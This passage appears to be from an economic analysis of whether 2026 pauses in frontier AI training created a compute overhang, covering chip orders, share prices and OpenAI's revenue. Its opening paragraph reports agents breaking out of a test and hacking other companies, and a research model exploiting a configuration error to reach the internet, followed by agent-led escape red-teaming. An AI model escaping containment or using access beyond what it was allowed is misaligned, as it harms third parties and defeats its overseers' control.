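OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first time, it paused after discovering that a swarm of its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, and it had resumed by mid-September, according to the L.A. Times. Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

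Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Acting alone, Anthropic committed only to letting independent monitors check its work. Luria didn't believe the laboratories would be slowing down until they announced a moratorium on training, which none had done.

Companies did not clearly change their spending plans in response. The big cloud companies' capital spending and Nvidia's purchase commitments kept rising, and Microsoft cut its forecast only because suppliers were late.

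That is weak evidence against the objection, because the critics wouldn't have expected chip orders to fall. OpenAI's products stayed on sale, its rivals kept training, and companies had ordered the chips long before the pause. At 2.43x a year, the compute stock grows by less than 3% in 11 days, so the pause couldn't have created a noticeable overhang even if every order had gone ahead.

Share prices hint at what investors would expect from a longer slowdown. Roytburg reports that on the Monday after Amodei's appeal, Nvidia fell by more than 3% and an index of semiconductor companies by almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%. This pattern fits Luria's prediction that the cloud companies would save money by buying fewer chips. But oil prices and interest rates were also rising that day, and chip shares may also have reacted more strongly to those than the cloud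 companies' shares did.

Chip shares fell further in December, although nobody had called a pause. OpenAI's revenue had stalled at $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its target, after a disappointing response to its new model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8% in a morning, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. That week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from investors instead of $30 billion, at a lower valuation. Mint's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Intel shares tumble up to 14%* also mentions troubles specific to Nvidia, including its chief executive's testimony to the Senate and an expected delay to its accounts.

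This episode resembles the critics' mechanism more closely than either pause did, because a weak model led to weak sales and then to less money for computing power. But it doesn't show an effect on chip factories. A fall in share prices or a smaller fundraising target doesn't cancel a chip order, and NDTV Profit cautions that slower growth at one large customer needn't reduce orders across the industry.
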